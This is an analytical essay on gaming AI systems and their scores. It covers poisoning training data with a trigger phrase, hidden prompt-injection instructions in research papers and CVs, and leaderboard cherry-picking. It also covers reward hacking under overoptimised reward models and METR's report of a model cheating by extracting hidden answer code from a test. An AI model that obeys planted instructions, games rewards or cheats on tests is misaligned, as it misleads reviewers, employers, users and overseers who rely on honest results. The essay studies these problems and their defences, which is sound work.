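Google's spam policy now explicitly covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", under which offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google clarified this on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules. The bans on hidden text, bought links and mass-produced pages apply to AI answers as well as ordinary results. Google says it was already enforcing them, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Liu and colleagues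 ran their tests before the clarification, so their results can't show whether it had any effect.

Google also told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", BGR reports. Outsiders can't check this, and the figure depends on what Google counts as spam. Germain says Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. OpenAI and Anthropic would not describe their defences to the BBC, according to India TV. Six of the ten tools' operators, including OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, acknowledged Liu and colleagues' report and said they would consider its recommendations.

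ChatGPT has started to restrict many of its searches to particular websites, and Search Engine Journal suggests that OpenAI does this partly to keep out spam. If so, the restriction resembles TrustRank, the defence against link farms, and will likewise put good sites that nobody has vetted yet at a disadvantage.

Excluding every site that accepts public posts would be more drastic. In a simulation, researchers at Cornell Tech planted text for open-source research tools to find, then tried three defences. Search Engine Journal reports that none stopped the attack without making the results worse. Excluding public posts, for instance, removes the first-hand experience that people share on forums.

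### Poisoned training text

Planting text in a model's training data is called *poisoning*. Many researchers had assumed an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues.

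Researchers trained models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added documents to the training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Adding 250 of these documents was enough for every size, while adding 100 did not work reliably. The number needed therefore did not rise in proportion to the amount of training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of that text.

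The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. Souly and colleagues don't know whether the result holds for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

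The trigger phrase was also a kind of data void, because no other document used it. The freelancers who added a rare punctuation mark to their CVs had the same advantage. But a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its shoes whenever someone asks about running has to compete with everything else written about running shoes, so the 250 documents are little guide to how much text it would need.

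### Do Russian websites shape chatbots' answers?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian stories in dozens of languages. They publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were aimed at language models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots had repeated the false claims about a third of the time, and that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to the network's articles.

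Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their own test, four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8 per cent. These references appeared mainly when a question closely matched a story that few other outlets had covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in coverage explained the results better than a successful campaign to influence the models.

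The two sets of figures differ partly because the studies asked different questions. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the story was true. Its result shows what can happen to someone who has already heard the rumour, but not how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda. Neither study shows that the network changed what a model learned in training, and the direct links suggest that some chatbots found the articles by searching. Alyukov and colleagues seem to be right about the cause, though a propagandist can also create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has written about.

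### Hidden instructions for AI reviewers

A *hidden instruction* is text that a writer hides from human readers but intends an AI system to obey. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most were commands to review the paper favourably, written in white or tiny type. A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo who co-wrote one of the papers defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI.

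The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence for instructions that ask for praise. In a statement that month, it called such instructions misconduct even where reviewers were forbidden to use AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. It accepted hidden instructions that only detect the use of AI.

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The instructions would make a language model put particular phrases into its review. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had helped write. Another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), warned authors that it might reject papers from its 2026 conference if they contained hidden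 requests for a good review.

Such requests can have a large effect on a review that a model writes alone. *Are We There Yet?* (Rui Ye and colleagues, 2024) found that hidden text raised a model's average rating from 5.34 to 7.99 out of 10 and cut its agreement with human reviewers from 53 to 16 per cent. Janis Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) also found simple instructions highly effective. But many of the models Keuper tested recommended accepting more than 95 per cent of papers without any manipulation, so authors had little to gain from manipulating them.

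The effect on a real decision is probably smaller. If one of four reviewers hands the paper to a model and the other three read it themselves, a rise of 2.65 in one rating adds only about 0.66 to the average. But reviewers do seem to hand papers to models often. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by models.

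### When the risk of cheating might help

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (2025) that hidden instructions can sometimes make peer review work better. In his model, referees can read a paper themselves or give it to an AI system, which takes less effort but may be inaccurate. If using AI takes little enough effort, every referee delegates. If the AI reviews are also too inaccurate to separate good papers from bad ones, peer review collapses.

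Suppose authors can hide instructions for AI reviewers in their papers, and journals sometimes catch them. When the chance of getting caught is intermediate, only authors of weak papers think the risk is worthwhile. In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 50 are good and the 50 weak ones all contain hidden instructions. A check that catches 40 per cent of these removes 20 weak papers, which raises the share of good papers among those left from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

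The other 30 weak papers still contain instructions that an AI referee might obey. This gives referees a reason to read some papers themselves, so in Gans's model they use AI for some papers and read others. If detection were perfect, no author would try to cheat, so the check would no longer reveal anything about quality.

Gans limits the result to AI reviews that take little effort and are inaccurate. When their quality is intermediate or high, the best policy is strong detection, because referees can then safely leave reviewing to AI. The conditions for the result may be hard to meet in practice. Software can easily find white text, so detection may be much better than intermediate if anyone checks. People with good papers may also hide instructions if they expect a careless AI review, and catching them would then reveal less about quality. The argument is a reason to be careful about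 how detection changes referees' behaviour, but only a weak reason to tolerate cheating.

### CVs written for a machine

Job applicants have hidden instructions in their CVs too. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the recruitment company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 CVs a year, around 10 per cent of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, put the figure at 1 per cent of the applications it handled in the first half of 2025. The companies may count different things, and neither figure measures how many applicants got a job this way.

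Laboratory evidence suggests that planted text can manipulate an unprotected system. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) reports that some kinds succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against language models screening CVs. The paper's best combination of defences reduced successful attacks by only about a quarter, and the defences also caused more wrongful rejections.

Applicants may be able to gain an advantage without hiding anything. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tended to favour CVs they had written. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. This is manipulation by the definition used so far, because it improves the wording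 without improving the applicant's ability, but many applicants who do it don't know they are gaming anything.

### Which older defences carry over

An employer or a conference can check for hidden text by comparing what a person sees with what a machine extracts, then investigating any difference. This works about as well as it did when websites hid repeated keywords in white type. It doesn't detect false statements in visible text, and it would not have flagged Liu and colleagues' posts, which contained no hidden text.

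Judging a page by its source is only partly effective against manipulation. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, so a stranger can benefit from posting on a respected site. Google's rule against exploiting another site's reputation exempts forums and other sites built for public posts. Spammers exploited the same weakness by opening accounts at reputable email services.

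AI search tools also use many pages that rank low in ordinary search. PC Press' *Istraživanje otkriva* reports a study in which 53 per cent of the sources in Google's AI Overviews were outside the first ten ordinary results, and 40 per cent were outside the first 100. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* reports that only 6.4 to 9.4 per cent of the pages ChatGPT cited appeared in Google's first five pages of results. Google's defences against link farms may therefore do little to protect people who use other companies' tools.

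Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent. The GEO company charged about a dollar for each of its 13 posts, so it costs little to mislead a tool that counts every post as an independent source. An official denial may not help either. The software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights, gave it an official page and planted contradictory stories elsewhere. PPC Land reports that almost all of the eight AI tools Ahrefs tested used the planted stories, even where the official page denied them. An established company might do better, because the invented one had no history that the tools could check.

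Rapid correction has kept email usable, but it is also harder with chatbots, because someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine can't easily tell that the answer is false. Removing the source may not be enough either. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, Doubao was still citing them over the next four days. A developer who finds poisoned documents in the training data may have to retrain the model, which costs far more than refitting a spam filter.

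Hidden instructions also exploit the way a language model receives its user's request and the document it is reading as one stream of text, so that it may follow instructions in either. Spam filters didn't have this weakness because they only weighed words. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully fixed, and advised organisations to limit the harm such a system can do if someone misleads it. For a conference or an employer, that could mean having a person read the paper or CV before anyone acts on the AI system's assessment.

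## What changes when the one gaming the score is an AI developer or an AI model?

People who hide instructions in their CVs are trying to influence an AI system from outside, but the companies that build AI systems also have scores to improve. Customers and investors use a model's score on a *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing AI models, to predict how useful the model will be. A developer can therefore gain from a higher score even if the model is no more useful than before.

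### Choosing the best of many entries

Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known leaderboards, scores models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that some developers entered many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and none from university laboratories.

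Every score contains some luck, because different visitors would have voted differently. If that luck has a standard deviation of 10 points and a developer enters ten equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about 15 points (1.54 standard deviations) above their true score. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points above. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

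LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary luck. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the luck. LMArena estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new visitors vote. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

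LMArena is probably closer to the truth about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from twenty. For the best of ten equally good versions to gain 100 points by luck, their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times what the margins on the paper's two copies suggest. Both sides have an interest in the answer. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters models on it.

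If the versions differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score partly selects for a better model. Suppose the versions' true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck in scoring has a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer of ten will then score about 34 points above the average version, and four-fifths of that lead will reflect better quality. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the winning version, and Singh and colleagues found nothing that guaranteed this.

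Developers can also train models on the requests that Arena visitors type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The limited benefit elsewhere suggests that much of the gain resembled Texarkana's test preparation more than general learning.

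### Leaked problems and faulty tests

A benchmark can mislead without anyone trying to game it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

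Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model, o3, had not consistently solved, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one case the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they would reject a correct solution that used another name. Such faults lower scores, which is measurement error rather than gaming. Because OpenAI reviewed only problems that its model tended to fail, the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

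OpenAI also found that problems had leaked into training data. It tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. This could have happened by accident, because the problems come from public code that developers collect for training. But a developer who deliberately trained on the answers could get the same scores, so no one can tell from the audit whether any developer did.

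The two faults make each other worse. A model can hardly guess a function name that the problem doesn't mention, but it may remember the name if it has seen the official solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a detail recalled from the software's release notes. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems without having seen the answers, the highest score possible without leaked answers would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent, so further gains would increasingly have reflected leaked answers.

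OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so lax that an incomplete solution passes. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Since only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or leaked answers.

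### Training against a predicted reward

Scores also shape a model during training. People can't judge every answer the model writes, so developers collect a sample of human choices between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, such as padding answers because the reward model overrates long ones.

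Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this can go. Asking people was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and fitted smaller ones to its choices. In one method, a language model writes n answers to a request and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true reward, meaning the large model's score for that answer, followed the formula

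true reward = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and assumes that predicted rewards follow a bell curve. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations above an average answer.

| Answers to choose from | Predicted reward | True reward |
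|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 1.16 |

Choosing among more answers helps at first. By 60,000 answers, the predicted reward is still rising, but the true reward has started to fall. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the reward model's errors were like luck in the Arena votes, a fixed share of each predicted gain would be real, and the true reward would keep rising, only more slowly than predicted. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls because extreme answers are unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, but answers ten times as long may not be.

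A flawed reward model doesn't always cause the kind of collapse Goodhart described, in which a regularity breaks down under pressure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that rates every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-rated one does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as the developer optimizes harder for the predicted reward.

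### What later studies found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices. It also affects reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these models judge held-back answers better than simpler reward models do, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a developer trains a model against them.

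More human judgments help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed a limit that grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that limit by only about 40 per cent in the simplest version of their formula. Their experimental results fit this pattern well, although they too used a large model's judgments in place of people's.

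A model's accuracy can start to fall early in training, even as its reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-back questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

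### One model with three scores

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. By 2026 some models were exploiting flaws in tests often enough to make the results hard to interpret.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks that it has also timed people doing. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As eWeek notes, it is not how long the model can run. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

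| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

How cheating is counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes out of six, or 50 per cent.

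Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out favours the model if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, and in this case doing so also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, which may have had similar problems.

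Models also differ in how often they cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. If all models gained equally from cheating, their ranking would stay the same, just as the lender could subtract a shift that was equal for every borrower. With rates this far apart, a benchmark that doesn't detect cheating partly ranks models by how readily they cheat. The CheatBench rates can't correct scores on other benchmarks, because cheating also depends on the task and the instructions. For example, telling a model to do its own work sometimes reduces cheating.

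Even a score that nobody has gamed may predict usefulness badly. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks models can handle in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmarks imply, partly because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new tests for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

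### How far the comparison with people holds

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but reward hacking can happen without anyone planning it. Training makes any behaviour that scored well more likely, so if a reward model overrates long answers, the model being trained will write longer ones even though nobody intends to deceive anyone. This still counts as manipulation because the definition does not require intent.

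Models can also search for weaknesses far more easily than people can. A borrower who tries different applications spends time and may arouse suspicion. Gao and colleagues had a model write up to 60,000 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward.

The theory of manipulation cost applies well to developers. Testing 27 versions of a model takes staff and computing time, a high rank is worth money, and Meta can afford to test more versions than a university can. A leaderboard that allows such testing partly measures who can enter the most versions, much as the lender's reports partly measured who had a helpful accountant.

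For a model in training, the designer can set the cost. A common method trains the model to maximise

predicted reward − λ × d²,

where d is again the distance from the original model and λ is a penalty that the designer chooses. The applicant in the lending example faced the same trade-off. But λ penalises every change, including improvements, as if a lender could make forging a payslip harder only by making it equally hard to pay off a car loan. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no better than stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

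The theory fits less well when a model finds a flaw in a test. In the lender's example, halving the slope halved the manipulation because each extra unit was harder for the applicant than the last. But once a model has learned to find the expected answer in a hidden file, doing so again takes almost no effort. Halving the reward for passing would probably change little, because cheating would still be the easiest way to pass. Repairing the test would remove the opportunity to cheat this way.

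Designers do have advantages that a lender lacks. They can run the same model thousands of times, read its written reasoning, and retrain it. They can also collect fresh human judgments during training and refit the reward model. If they do this in k equally spaced rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra true reward of β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much true reward as going from two to four.

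Retraining a model to stop cheating is harder to evaluate. Detected cheating may fall because the model cheats less or because the detector misses more of it, and the measured rate alone doesn't show which. METR therefore said it could become more worried if future models showed far less visible misbehaviour. Jacob and Levitt could check their detector of cheating teachers by retesting the children under close supervision. Retesting an AI model provides the same check only if the model can't cheat on the second test too.
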